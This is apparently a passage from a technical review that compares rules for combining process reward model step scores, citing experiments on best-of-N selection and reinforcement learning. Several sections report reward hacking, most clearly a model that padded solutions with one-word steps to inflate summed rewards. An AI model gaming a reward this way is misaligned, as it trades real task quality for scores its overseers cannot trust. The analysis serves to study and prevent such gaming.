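| Step scores | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.454 | 0.821 | 0.70 |
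| Without the 0.7 | 0.648 | 0.865 | 0.80 |
| Without the last 0.9 | 0.504 | 0.796 | 0.70 |

Deleting a step raises the geometric mean of the scores only if the step scored below that mean, and it raises the minimum only if the step alone had the lowest score.

In practice, the PRM scores the shortened solution again and may give it lower step scores because of the gap. Zheng tested how often deleting a step still helps a solution get chosen. For each problem, each method chose from 32 solutions, one of which was a copy of a solution with a step removed. The test used seven PRMs and two sets of mathematics problems, for 14 combinations. In all 14, the edit changed the product's choice more often than the geometric mean's, by 9.6 percentage points on average. It also changed the product's choice more often than the minimum's, by an average of 10.1 points.

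The size of the effect depends heavily on the PRM. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, in cases where the edited copy hadn't displaced either rule's original choice, the product switched its choice on 12 of 397 grade-school problems and the geometric mean on 7. On the harder problems, the counts were 17 and 11 out of 302. Neither difference was statistically significant. The PRMs also detected some of the gaps, since removing a necessary step raised the product less often than removing a redundant one.

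People mostly agreed that the deletions did damage. In 200 cases where the two rules disagreed after a deletion, most judges preferred the geometric mean's choice in 113, preferred the product's in one, and had no preference in 84. In a separate study of unedited solutions, most judges had no preference in 374 of 420 comparisons. The product does favor solutions with missing steps, but this may seldom matter when steps haven't been deliberately removed.

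### The geometric mean as a repair

Taking the nth root removes the automatic penalty for length. In logarithms, the product adds the log scores and the geometric mean averages them:

ln GM = (ln s₁ + … + ln sₙ) / n.

The product and the geometric mean rank solutions identically if they all have the same number of steps, but can disagree otherwise. For example, if solution A has five steps scored 0.90, B has four scored 0.99 and one scored 0.70, and C has ten scored 0.95, the product ranks B first. Their geometric means are 0.900, 0.924 and 0.950, so the geometric mean ranks C first.

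The geometric mean, unlike the product, is not the probability that the solution is correct. Five steps at 0.90 and fifty steps at 0.90 both have a geometric mean of 0.90, but the first solution is correct with probability 0.59 and the second with probability 0.005. Correcting the length bias this way assumes that a solution's length carries no information about its risk of error.

The geometric mean also rewards padding. A solution with four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.50 has a product of 0.48 and a geometric mean of 0.86. Adding twenty trivial steps at 0.99 lowers the product to 0.39 but raises the geometric mean to 0.96, even though the doubtful step hasn't changed. Zheng describes a compromise that divides the sum of the log scores by a power of the number of steps. A power of 0 gives the same ranking as the product, and a power of 1 gives the same ranking as the geometric mean. Powers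 between 0 and 1 remove part of the length penalty, but the formula doesn't determine which power is right.

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, use the geometric mean of step scores for problems that involve images. Their system weakens the scores of steps that rely on a doubtful reading of the image, and they wanted a rule that responds to the size of each score. They also use a geometric mean to combine the support for separate claims about the image, because one misread fact can ruin the whole solution. If four claims have full support and a fifth has 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.40, while the ordinary mean is 0.80. But a single low score has less effect as the number of claims grows. With nineteen fully supported claims and one at 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.79.

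### One wrong step is enough

The usual argument for the minimum is that a single wrong step invalidates the whole chain. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) keeps the minimum as its default for this reason, although the mean did slightly better in its tests. The argument counts against the mean, which lets good steps make up for a bad one. But the product is also close to 0 whenever one score is, so the argument doesn't favour the minimum over the product.

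A stronger reason to use the minimum is that neighbouring scores often reflect the same uncertainty. Suppose step 3 introduces a formula that has a 0.7 chance of being the right one, and steps 4, 5 and 6 apply it correctly. Strictly conditional scores would be 0.7 for step 3 and close to 1 for the others. But a PRM may give a low score to every step that uses a doubtful formula. With four scores of 0.7, the product is 0.24 and the minimum is 0.7, which is correct because all four steps are right or wrong together.

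If the four doubts are independent, the product, 0.24, is correct and the minimum is almost three times too high. A chain is no more likely to be right than its weakest step, just as a machine is no more reliable than its least reliable part, so the minimum is too optimistic unless the doubts coincide.

Many solutions probably fall between these cases. Suppose three scores of 0.7 come from one doubtful formula and two scores of 0.8 come from a separate doubt about a diagram. The solution is correct with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, whereas the product of the five scores is 0.22 and the minimum is 0.7. Calculating 0.56 requires knowing which scores share a cause, and the scores don't contain that information.

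### What the minimum leaves out

The minimum doesn't change when a second doubtful step appears. A ten-step solution with nine scores of 0.99 and one of 0.60 has the same minimum as a solution with five scores of 0.99 and five of 0.60. If the errors are independent, the first solution is correct with probability 0.55 and the second with probability 0.07. The minimum would be enough if the PRM had scored one step at 0, because a second error can't make a wrong solution any more wrong. But a step scored at 0.60 is more likely right than wrong, so whether the solution is correct still depends on the other steps.

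The minimum also depends on a single step score, which may be wrong. Suppose a PRM gives a score of 0.95 to 98% of correct steps but mistakenly gives 0.30 to the other 2%. If these mistakes are independent, a correct five-step solution has a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a correct forty-step solution has a 55% chance. One mistake lowers the minimum to 0.30 and cuts the product by about two thirds. Averaging the step scores reduces the effect of such a mistake, but it reduces the effect of a real error in the solution by just as much.

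*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) scores each step for validity and redundancy. Taking the minimum validity score worked much better than taking the arithmetic or geometric mean, but for redundancy both means did slightly better than the corresponding rule, which takes the maximum. The paper suggests that its redundancy scores were less accurate, so averaging helped to remove noise. If that is right, the minimum is only worth using with a fairly accurate PRM.

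The minimum also falls as solutions get longer, because more scores mean more chances of a low one. If scores are independent and spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the expected minimum of n scores is 0.8 + 0.2/(n + 1). Going from 4 steps to 19 lowers it from 0.84 to 0.81, while the expected product drops from 0.66 to 0.14. If long solutions are as reliable as short ones, the minimum is therefore less biased than the product, but if each step adds its own risk, the minimum barely reflects it.

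### The soft minimum

A rule between the mean and the minimum can give low scores extra weight without throwing the others away. The soft minimum is a weighted average,

soft minimum = w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ, where wₜ = e^(−sₜ/τ) / (e^(−s₁/τ) + … + e^(−sₙ/τ)).

The temperature τ sets how unequal the weights are. As τ approaches 0, the lowest score takes all the weight and the result approaches the minimum. As τ grows, the weights even out and the result approaches the mean. For Solution B, with four scores of 0.99 and one of 0.70, the results are as follows:

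| Temperature τ | Weight of the 0.70 | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.700 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.752 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.917 |
| Very large | 0.20 | 0.932 |

With the soft minimum, a second doubtful step lowers the chain's score. If another of B's scores drops to 0.70, the soft minimum at τ = 0.1 falls from 0.752 to 0.722. The product would fall by almost 30%, so the soft minimum still treats repeated doubts much more like the minimum does. No temperature turns the soft minimum into the product, and it isn't the probability that the solution is correct.

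The soft minimum can also fall when a good step improves. If one of B's strong steps scored 0.95 instead of 0.99, the soft minimum at τ = 0.1 would rise from 0.752 to 0.755. Raising a good step's score shifts weight from that step to the bad one, which can lower the average. Engineers require that repairing a component never makes a system worse, and the soft minimum breaks that rule whenever a step's score is more than τ above the soft minimum itself. The effect is small here, but it matters when a model learns from the formula.

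### Learning step scores from final answers

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) use the weakest-link idea to train the PRM itself. They wanted to identify wrong steps using data that record only whether the final answer is right. Existing methods either add or average the step scores, which gives every step the same credit, or estimate each step's value by sampling continuations. Jia and colleagues object that neither approach bases credit on whether the step is correct.

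They treat the task as multiple instance learning, a method for data in which groups are labeled but their members are not. For example, a hospital may record that a microscope slide shows cancer without recording where. The slide is a bag, its small regions are instances, and the bag is positive if at least one instance is. A classifier gives each instance a probability, and a pooling function combines these into a prediction for the bag. Training compares only that prediction with the label, so the classifier has to learn which instances are responsible.

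Here a bag is a whole solution, and its instances are the partial solutions that end after step 1, step 2 and so on. The classifier estimates pₜ, the probability that the solution contains an error by the end of step t. A solution with a wrong answer is a positive bag. The most direct pooling function is the maximum, since a solution is wrong if any partial solution contains an error. Taking the highest error probability is the same as taking the lowest correctness score.

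Max pooling failed when Jia and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's ability to find errors first improved and then collapsed. On 1,024 incorrect solutions, its error probabilities stayed near 0 until the final step and then jumped, which showed that it had become an outcome reward model (ORM). This happened because the instances are nested, so the last one contains the entire solution and its label is always the same as the bag's. A model can therefore fit every training label by classifying the last instance and giving all the others a 0.

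Their replacement is the soft minimum turned upside down, so that it gives extra weight to high error probabilities:

pooled = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, where wₜ = e^(pₜ/α) / (e^(p₁/α) + … + e^(pₙ/α)).

A low temperature α brings the pooled prediction close to the maximum, and a high one brings it close to the average. If a ten-step solution has its first error at step 6 and its answer is wrong, the pooled prediction should be 1.

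| Error probabilities after steps 1 to 10 | Pooled, α = 0.1 | Pooled, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine 0s, then a 1 (the collapse) | 0.9996 | 0.23 |
| Five 0s, then five 1s (correct) | 0.99995 | 0.73 |
| Ten 1s | 1 | 1 |

At α = 1, the collapsed model makes a bad prediction, so training pushes it away from that solution. But the model that places the error correctly also falls short of 1, and it could do better by marking the five good steps as wrong. Other solutions have to prevent this. If the same good beginnings also occur in solutions with right answers, marking them as wrong worsens the predictions for those solutions more than it improves this one. At α = 0.1, both the correct pattern and the collapse lose almost nothing.

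The paper's theorems show that if the temperature α is low enough, only the true labels minimise the expected loss, except on instances that practically never occur. They also show that as a classifier's loss approaches this minimum, its labels approach the true ones. The theorems rely on two assumptions. The first is that a solution has a wrong answer exactly when it contains an error. The second is that there is a limit to how much more often any set of error-free partial solutions occurs in wrong solutions than in right ones. The second assumption fails on problems that the model never solves, because even a correct first step then occurs only in solutions with wrong answers.

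The proof requires α to be below 1/(2(u + 1)), where u solves u · eᵘ = (N − 1)/e and N is the largest number of steps. This limit is about 0.24 for ten steps and never exceeds 0.5. The proof also requires a condition on how often good beginnings occur in wrong solutions. The main experiments used α = 1, so the proof doesn't cover them. The theorems also describe the best possible solution with unlimited data, and they don't show that training will find it.

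Because of the soft minimum's odd property, ordinary training on a wrong solution would push the lowest error probabilities further down, so an early mistake about where the error lies could reinforce itself. Jia and colleagues avoid this by treating the weights as constants during each update. In a test with α = 0.2, this raised the average F1 on ProcessBench from 62.5 to 64.3.

For the main comparison, they trained on the solutions from *Math-Shepherd* and used only the final-answer labels. ImplicitPRM, one of the rival methods, learns from the same labels but makes the step scores add up to the solution's score. PQM learns to rank the steps by their value and needs labels from sampled continuations. These are the F1 scores for finding the first error, all from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

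| Training method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted pooling | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
| PQM | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| ImplicitPRM | 45.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 32.5 |
| *Math-Shepherd* labels | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |

The lead was larger with a smaller Llama model, at 37.6 against 30.9 for the next best method. The 7-billion-parameter model's advantage comes from the easier problems. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, it found the first error in only 11% of the faulty solutions, though it correctly accepted 85% of the sound ones. Jia and colleagues chose α = 1 because it scored best on the MATH part of ProcessBench, so they used some human step labels, but not to train the model.

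They then tested the PRM on 500 problems, using solutions from three models. For each problem, the PRM chose among 8, 32 or 64 solutions from one model. Its choices were right 55.2% of the time on average, compared with 54.2% for the next-best method, which cleans up the *Math-Shepherd* labels, and 50.2% for a majority vote. With 64 solutions, the new PRM was the most accurate method for all three models, by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points, or four to nine problems.

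Jia and colleagues ranked the solutions by multiplying their step scores. This is surprising because each score already covers the whole solution up to that step. The last score would fit better, as would the minimum, which the paper is named after. The paper doesn't compare the three rules, so it isn't clear whether multiplying helped or hurt.

A separate experiment compared pooling functions on 30,000 solutions with more accurate labels, based on whether people found any error in the reasoning. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, softmax-weighted pooling reached its best F1, 64.3, at α = 0.2. It beat simply averaging the probabilities and three other common methods, and came close to a PRM trained on full step labels. The experiment did not test max pooling.

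Right answers with faulty reasoning aren't the main cause of the jump from about 40 to 64. When Jia and colleagues replaced a fifth of the correct solutions with faulty ones still marked correct, F1 fell only to 62.0. The two experiments also used different base models, training solutions and temperatures, any of which could account for more of the jump.

On questions from 14 fields, including law and chemistry, the method reached an F1 of 46.0, compared with 49.5 for a PRM trained on step labels. The best temperature on these questions was 0.03, which is very close to taking the maximum. Max pooling's collapse may therefore depend on the data and on how training proceeds. The best value of α ranged from 0.03 to 1 across the three sets of experiments, and the theory does not predict the best value for a new set.

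## What does adding step rewards assume?

Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards, a convention that long predates its use on language models. Its standard setting is the Markov decision process, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The reward and the probability of each new state depend only on the current state and the action. For example, a robot might earn one point for every can it picks up in a car park. The sum of its rewards is the number of cans it collects, which is what its owner wants to increase. Each can is worth the same however many the robot already has, and missing the next one doesn't make the earlier ones worth less.

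Adding also makes the return easy to compute. If Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, then

Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁.

The expected return is the expected reward now plus γ times the expected return from the next state. The robot can therefore choose its next move without tracking its past rewards, and an algorithm can work with averages.

The minimum doesn't work this way. Suppose the current step scores 0.5, and the lowest score in the rest of the solution will be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The lowest score overall will then be 0 or 0.5, which averages 0.25. An algorithm that stores only the average of the later minimum, 0.5, would take the minimum of that and the current 0.5, and wrongly get 0.5. The product doesn't have this problem, since multiplying the current 0.5 by the average of 0 and 1 gives 0.25, the same as averaging 0.5 × 0 and 0.5 × 1. Convenience is therefore a reason to prefer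 the sum to the minimum, but little reason to prefer it to the product.

### Is a correct step a gain?

Adding step rewards assumes that each correct step is valuable in itself. But the task is to solve the problem, and a proof with thirty correct lines is worth no more than one with ten. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, the sum of the scores is the expected number of correct steps. Training on that sum encourages a model to write many correct steps, whether or not they help solve the problem.

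Suppose a padded solution has 20 harmless steps, such as restatements of the problem, that score 0.9 each, followed by one wrong step that scores 0.1. A clean solution has eight steps that score 0.9 each.

| Rule | Padded solution | Clean solution |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 18.1 | 7.2 |
| Mean | 0.862 | 0.900 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.012 | 0.430 |

Only the sum ranks the padded solution higher, and the wrong step adds 0.1 to its total. Discounting helps a little. With γ = 0.9, the padded solution still leads by 7.9 to 5.1, but steps that score 0.9 each can't bring the sum above 9, however many are added. However, the same discount cuts a reward for the right answer at step 21 to 12% of its value.

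In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that a model learned to pad its solutions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, giving it 5 points for a right answer plus the PRM's score for every step, so six steps scored at 0.9 earned more than the right answer did. The solutions grew longer until some steps consisted of a single word or an emoji. One solution had a return of 146.42, and its last steps included the words "ready" and "nothing", which the PRM scored at 0.12 and 0.13. Because these scores were above 0, each such step still increased the return.

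This model solved 24.9% of the problems in the MATH test set before training and 11.2% after one pass through the training data. Training on final answers alone raised the score to 30.6%. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites other reports of models that add correct but unnecessary steps without getting more answers right. *Stop Summation* (2025) attributes much of the reward hacking that PRMs cause to summed credit.

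One fix is to add up losses instead of gains. Gao and colleagues subtract a threshold from every score and replace any positive result with 0, a method they call Clip. With a threshold of 0.9, the clean solution gets 0 and the padded one gets −0.8. With a threshold of 1, each step's reward is minus its probability of being wrong, and the totals are −0.8 and −2.9. Engineers add failure probabilities in the same way to get an upper limit on a series system's risk of failure. But the model now has an incentive to leave steps out rather than add them, because every step with any doubt lowers the total.

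### Rewards that cancel out

Padding is an old problem. In the 1990s, researchers trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal and rewarded it for progress. It learned to ride in circles, because part of each lap took it towards the goal and earned the reward again. These extra rewards are called shaping rewards. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out when adding them leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

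Their method gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, much like a height on a map. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a solution that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The sum telescopes because every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If all final states have a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀). This is the same for every solution to a given problem, so the shaping rewards can't change which policy is best. With γ = 1, the cyclist gains nothing by riding in circles, because riding away from the goal loses as much reward as riding back gains.

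*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, conversely, any shaping reward that isn't a difference of potentials can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Showing that such a reward is safe therefore requires knowing more about the environment. A fixed 0.9 for every harmless step isn't a difference of potentials, so it carries this risk.

For reasoning, the obvious potential is the value score, which is the chance of reaching the right answer from the current step. With γ = 1, a step's reward is then the change in that chance. Suppose the chance starts at 0.4, rises to 0.7 after a good substitution, stays at 0.7 while the model restates the problem, and drops to 0.3 after a mistake. The rewards are 0.3, 0 and −0.4. They sum to −0.1, the final value minus the initial one, and twenty more restatements would not change that sum.

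This is the strongest case for adding step rewards, but the sum is unusual because it ranks solutions to the same problem only by their last value score. The changes add up to the last score minus the initial one, and the initial one is the same for every solution. Mistakes in the middle scores cancel, but a policy can still raise its reward by writing an ending that the PRM scores too highly. Replacing the last score with the checked outcome, 1 or 0, prevents this.

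It also removes most of the reason for having step rewards. The rewards from step t onwards now add up to the outcome minus the value just before step t. That value doesn't depend on what the model writes at step t, so subtracting it doesn't change which steps training favours on average. The subtraction can make learning less noisy, but PPO already subtracts a similar estimate.

### Progress according to another model

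Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, get more out of the same idea by leaving the later changes out of a step's credit. They use the change in the chance of success under a second model, the prover. The policy π is credited for step a in state s with

Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a).

Here Q^π is the policy's chance of success after the step, A^μ is how much the step changes the prover's chance, and α is the weight on the second term. A restatement still earns no credit for progress. But the total credit no longer reduces to the outcome minus a constant, so it can carry new information.

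The case for rewarding changes in the chance of success, rather than its level, is clearest in a search that keeps only the best few partial solutions. In one example, a step from a promising state lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a step from a poor state raises it by 0.20. Ranking by value, the chance of success after the step, keeps the first and discards the second. Adding the change to the value makes the search more likely to keep the second.

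The prover has to differ from the policy. If they are the same model, the progress term only repeats the training signal from the outcome reward. A very weak or very strong prover is no use either, because it fails or succeeds whatever steps came before. Setlur and colleagues found that rewarding steps by a strong prover's *value* produced policies that only rephrased the question. This is padding again, since the prover can still solve the problem after any number of rephrasings, so each one gets a high score.

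They build provers of adjustable strength by letting the policy make K attempts and counting a success if any attempt is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability Q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. If a good step raises Q from 0.1 to 0.2, the chance of success for a prover with K = 4 rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the step's progress is 0.25 instead of 0.10. With K = 32, the chance rises only from 0.966 to 0.999, so the progress is about 0.03. In their search experiments, K = 4 worked best for most policies.

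Their more general main theorem guarantees an improvement that grows with how much the prover's progress scores vary between the policy's possible steps, and shrinks if the prover and the policy rank those steps in opposite orders. A weaker model can therefore be a useful prover for a stronger one. In reinforcement learning on MATH with Gemma models, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for the 9-billion-parameter policy. Progress rewards raised accuracy by 11% for the smaller policy and 15% for the larger, over 7% more than outcome rewards alone, and learning was about six times as sample-efficient.

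Gao and colleagues also use a method called Delta, which makes later scores cancel when the rewards are added. Each step's reward is its own PRM score minus the next step's, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets only the outcome reward. If the first three steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 and a final step follows, the PRM rewards are 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0. Summing these from the first, second or third step onwards gives 0.9, 0.6 or 0.8, so each of those steps is credited with its own score plus the outcome reward.

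Delta stopped the collapse, but the model scored only 30.7% on MATH, against 30.6% with final-answer rewards alone. Combining Delta with Clip gave 31.4%. The much larger gain that Setlur and colleagues report may come from the prover, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

### Adding logarithms

Adding the logarithms of step scores is equivalent to multiplying the scores, so padding can't raise the total. The clean solution above gets 8 × ln 0.9 = −0.84. The padded solution gets −4.41, and over half of that comes from its one wrong step.

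Implicit process rewards are also logarithms, though of a ratio. ImplicitPRM, which Jia and colleagues used as a comparison for their own method, trains a language model π next to a frozen copy π₀ of its starting point. The reward for step t is

rₜ = β · ln[π(step t) / π₀(step t)],

where both probabilities are conditional on the text so far and β is a scale factor. Adding these rewards multiplies the ratios, and by the chain rule the total is β · ln[π(solution) / π₀(solution)]. Training pushes this total up for solutions with right answers and down for the others.

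The running total is also a kind of forecast of R, the total for a finished solution, because the ratio π/π₀ for the part already written equals the average of e^(R/β) over all of π₀'s possible completions. Each step's reward is the change in that forecast, so implicit rewards telescope like progress rewards. But a ratio, unlike a probability, can be above 1. An extra step can raise the total whenever π gives its wording a higher probability than π₀ does, even if the step contributes nothing to the solution.

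Sullivan and Koller (2026) use "implicit" in another sense in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. GRPO, a popular alternative to PPO, samples a group of solutions to each problem. Every token in a solution gets the same credit, which is the solution's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Sullivan and Koller prove that, under mild assumptions, this has the same effect as step-level credit wherever solutions share a beginning. If three solutions start with the same words and two of them reach the right answer, the shared words in effect get a reward of 2/3, a sampled value score obtained without a PRM.

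### Summing later scores to reduce noise

GRPO learns nothing from final answers if every solution in a group is wrong, because all the rewards equal the average. For 45.6% of MATH problems, this was the situation of the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model in *VeriGate* (May 2026). The method brings in a PRM for just these groups and otherwise leaves GRPO alone. It credits step j with its own score plus all the later ones,

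cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S,

where S is the number of steps. It then subtracts the group's average c and divides by the standard deviation.

Step rewards are added because single PRM scores are noisy. A step can look good and lead nowhere, or look doubtful and lead to a solution, and later scores provide more evidence about whether it was useful. If 16 scores have independent errors of about 0.2 each, their sum has an error of about 0.8, or 0.05 per score. Adding later scores helps only to the extent that they depend on whether the early step was useful.

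The paper reports relative gains over GRPO that average about 20% across six test sets for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger. Over two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from the AMC competition problems, where its accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. The larger model's biggest relative gain, on AIME, came from solving one more problem out of 30.

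The smaller model's other runs help show where the gain comes from. "Gated" means the PRM scores count only when every answer in the group is wrong.

| Training signal | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Final answers only, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Final answers only, Dr. GRPO (a corrected variant) | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, gated | 26.7 |
| Each step's own score, gated | 25.3 |
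| Sum of own and later scores | 21.7 |
| Sum of own and later scores, gated (*VeriGate*) | 27.8 |

With the gate on, adding the later scores improves results by 2.5 points over using each step's own score, which fits the argument about noise. But the gate improves the sum's results by 6.1 points and the product's by 16.7. The gated product comes within 1.1 points of *VeriGate*, so these results are better evidence for trusting the answer check than for adding.

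Subtracting the group average doesn't remove the reward for length either. The paper proves that *VeriGate*'s credit stays the same if all the values of c in a group shift or stretch together. But a PRM that scores every step 0.1 too high raises cⱼ by 0.1 for each step from j onward, and longer solutions have more of those steps. Suppose a group has one four-step and one eight-step solution, both wrong, with every step scored 0.9. The average c is 3.45. Summed over its steps, the short solution's c is 4.8 below average, and the long one's is 4.8 above. The last step also gets the lowest credit in its solution, or ties for it, however good the step is. The gate confines these effects to problems that the model always fails, and the smaller model's limit of 512 tokens per solution leaves little room for padding.

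### Averaging instead of adding

Dividing the sum by the number of steps is the simplest cure for length. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, do this for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Their judge, a 9-billion-parameter model, sorts each step into one of nine classes. A step that completes part of the task scores 0.15, an ordinary step on the right path scores 0, and a harmful action scores −0.15. The reward for a whole attempt is

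R = S_attempt + 2 × (mean step score),

where S_attempt is the judge's separate score for the attempt as a whole. Wan and colleagues chose the mean so that an agent earns nothing extra for taking more steps.

In a test on presentation software, adding the step term raised success on new tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. Repeated runs in the same study typically varied by about 2 points, so a single comparison of this size is encouraging but not conclusive. Giving each step its own score on top of the shared reward produced no consistent gain, with results ranging from 10.0 points worse to 10.3 points better across six settings.

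The mean doesn't stop every kind of padding, because adding any step that scores above the current mean raises it. If a solution's scores are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.98, adding five copies of the last line lifts the mean from 0.845 to 0.92. Gao and colleagues repeated the last sentence of a real solution and found that, with enough repetitions, the length-normalised reward ranked the padded version above the original.

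Averaging can also obscure a fatal step among good ones. If every other step scores 0.9, a single step at 0.1 lowers the mean by 0.16 in a five-step solution, by 0.038 in the padded 21-step solution, and by 0.008 in a hundred-step solution. The clean solution's mean of 0.900 is only slightly higher than the padded solution's 0.862. If the clean solution's eight steps had each scored 0.85, its mean would have been lower than the padded solution's, but its product would still have been much higher, at 0.27 compared with 0.012.

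A separate outcome reward limits how far good steps can make up for a wrong answer. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) train data-analysis agents on half the outcome reward plus half the mean step score, with all scores between 0 and 1. They also replace the last step's score with the outcome when the two disagree. A right answer then always earns more than 0.5 and a wrong one less, however many good steps come before it.

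The mean still determines how wrong answers rank against each other. An attempt with two good steps and a wrong final step earns 0.33, while one with nine good steps and the same wrong final step earns 0.45. If every attempt in a group fails, GRPO pushes the agent towards the longer one, even if the seven extra steps did nothing.

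## Which rule picks the best answer from many samples?

Best-of-N is the simplest test of an aggregation rule. Every rule selects from the same scored solutions, so any difference in accuracy comes from the rule. The choice of rule can only affect accuracy on problems where some of the N answers are right and others are wrong, which limits how much accuracy can differ between rules.

### Four problems out of 500

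Lightman and colleagues compared the product and the minimum on 500 MATH problems, with 1,860 solutions to each. Their PRM gave each step a probability of being positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step might, for example, be technically valid but a poor suggestion. They also compared counting the neutral probability as correct with counting it as wrong.

| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
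| Neutral counts as correct | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as wrong | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The paper calls these differences minor. The best setting solved 391 problems and the worst solved 387. Even if they disagreed on only four problems, one of two equally good settings would win all four by chance one time in eight. Which rule scores higher also depends on how neutral steps are counted. Counting them as wrong slightly lowers the score of every slightly odd step, and the product accumulates all of these reductions while the minimum depends on one step. That could explain why only the product did worse, but gaps this small may be due to chance.

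The choice of grader mattered much more. An ORM picked a correct answer for 72.4% of the problems, and a majority vote, which picks the most common final answer without a grader, did so for 69.6%. The PRM with the product rule picked a correct answer for 43 more problems than the vote.

### When the last score wins

Zhang and colleagues added the last score to the comparison and tested six PRMs trained on different labels. Each PRM chose from eight solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The figures are average accuracies, in per cent, over seven sets of problems.

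| Training labels | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, hard, 860,000 solutions | 64.1 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| Sampled, hard, 3 million | 64.0 | 65.5 | 66.9 |
| Sampled, soft, 3 million | 63.7 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| Sampled, from *Math-Shepherd*, 440,000 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| Human, 264,000 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 64.7 |
| Model judge, 860,000 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

Using the last score worked best with all four kinds of sampled label, while using the minimum worked best with human labels and with a judge's labels. Zhang and colleagues say this is because sampled labels produce value scores, and the last of these already takes the whole solution into account.

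Suppose one solution has a 0.3 chance of reaching the right answer after each of its first two steps. A useful substitution then raises the chance to 0.9 after the third step and 0.95 after the fourth. A second solution stays at 0.6 for all four steps. The last score ranks the first solution higher, by 0.95 to 0.6. The minimum ranks the second higher, by 0.6 to 0.3, and so does the product, by 0.130 to 0.077. The minimum and the product both penalise the first solution for a difficulty it has already overcome, and the product counts that difficulty twice because two steps came before the substitution.

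At the last step there is nothing left to complete, so the sampled label shows only whether the answer is right. An ORM learns to predict the same thing, so with sampled labels the last-score rule uses the PRM much like an ORM.

With human labels, choosing the solution with the best last correctness score did only 0.9 points worse than choosing by the minimum score. A larger gap would be expected because the last score covers only the final step, so a solution that scores 0.1 at step 3 and 0.99 at the end would rank highly. But the PRM also takes the earlier steps as input, so an early error probably lowers the later scores too.

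A majority vote got 66.2% of the problems right, and at least one of the eight answers was right on 74.7%. All these gaps are small compared with that 8.5-point difference. Only two of the table's 18 combinations beat the vote, both using the last score with hard sampled labels, and the better one beat it by 0.7 points.

### How far the pattern holds

Zhang and colleagues also tested the rules on Chinese problems and with solutions from a 72-billion-parameter model. The next table gives results on all four tests for two PRMs fine-tuned from the same Qwen model, one trained on human labels and the other on *Math-Shepherd*'s sampled labels. Each cell shows the accuracy for the minimum, the product and the last score, in that order.

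| Problems and model writing the solutions | Human labels | Sampled labels |
|---|---|---|
| English, 7 billion | 65.6 / 64.9 / 64.7 | 64.9 / 64.3 / 65.4 |
| English, 72 billion | 69.2 / 69.4 / 68.6 | 69.4 / 69.5 / 69.3 |
| Chinese, 7 billion | 79.9 / 79.6 / 79.4 | 80.8 / 80.0 / 79.9 |
| Chinese, 72 billion | 82.3 / 82.4 / 83.3 | 82.0 / 82.6 / 83.6 |

Each of the three rules does best at least once for each PRM. If the labels explain which rule does best, the last score should do better, relative to the minimum, with sampled labels than with human ones. It does in three of the four tests. But the last score also does best for both PRMs on the Chinese problems with the larger model, so the labels explain at most part of the results.

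A wider test on the English problems covered 11 PRMs, most of them built by other groups. With the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions, the product was best for four PRMs, the minimum for four and the last score for three. Three of the PRMs trained on sampled labels did better with the product or the minimum than with the last score. With the 72-billion-parameter model's solutions, the product was best for eight PRMs and tied with the last score for another.

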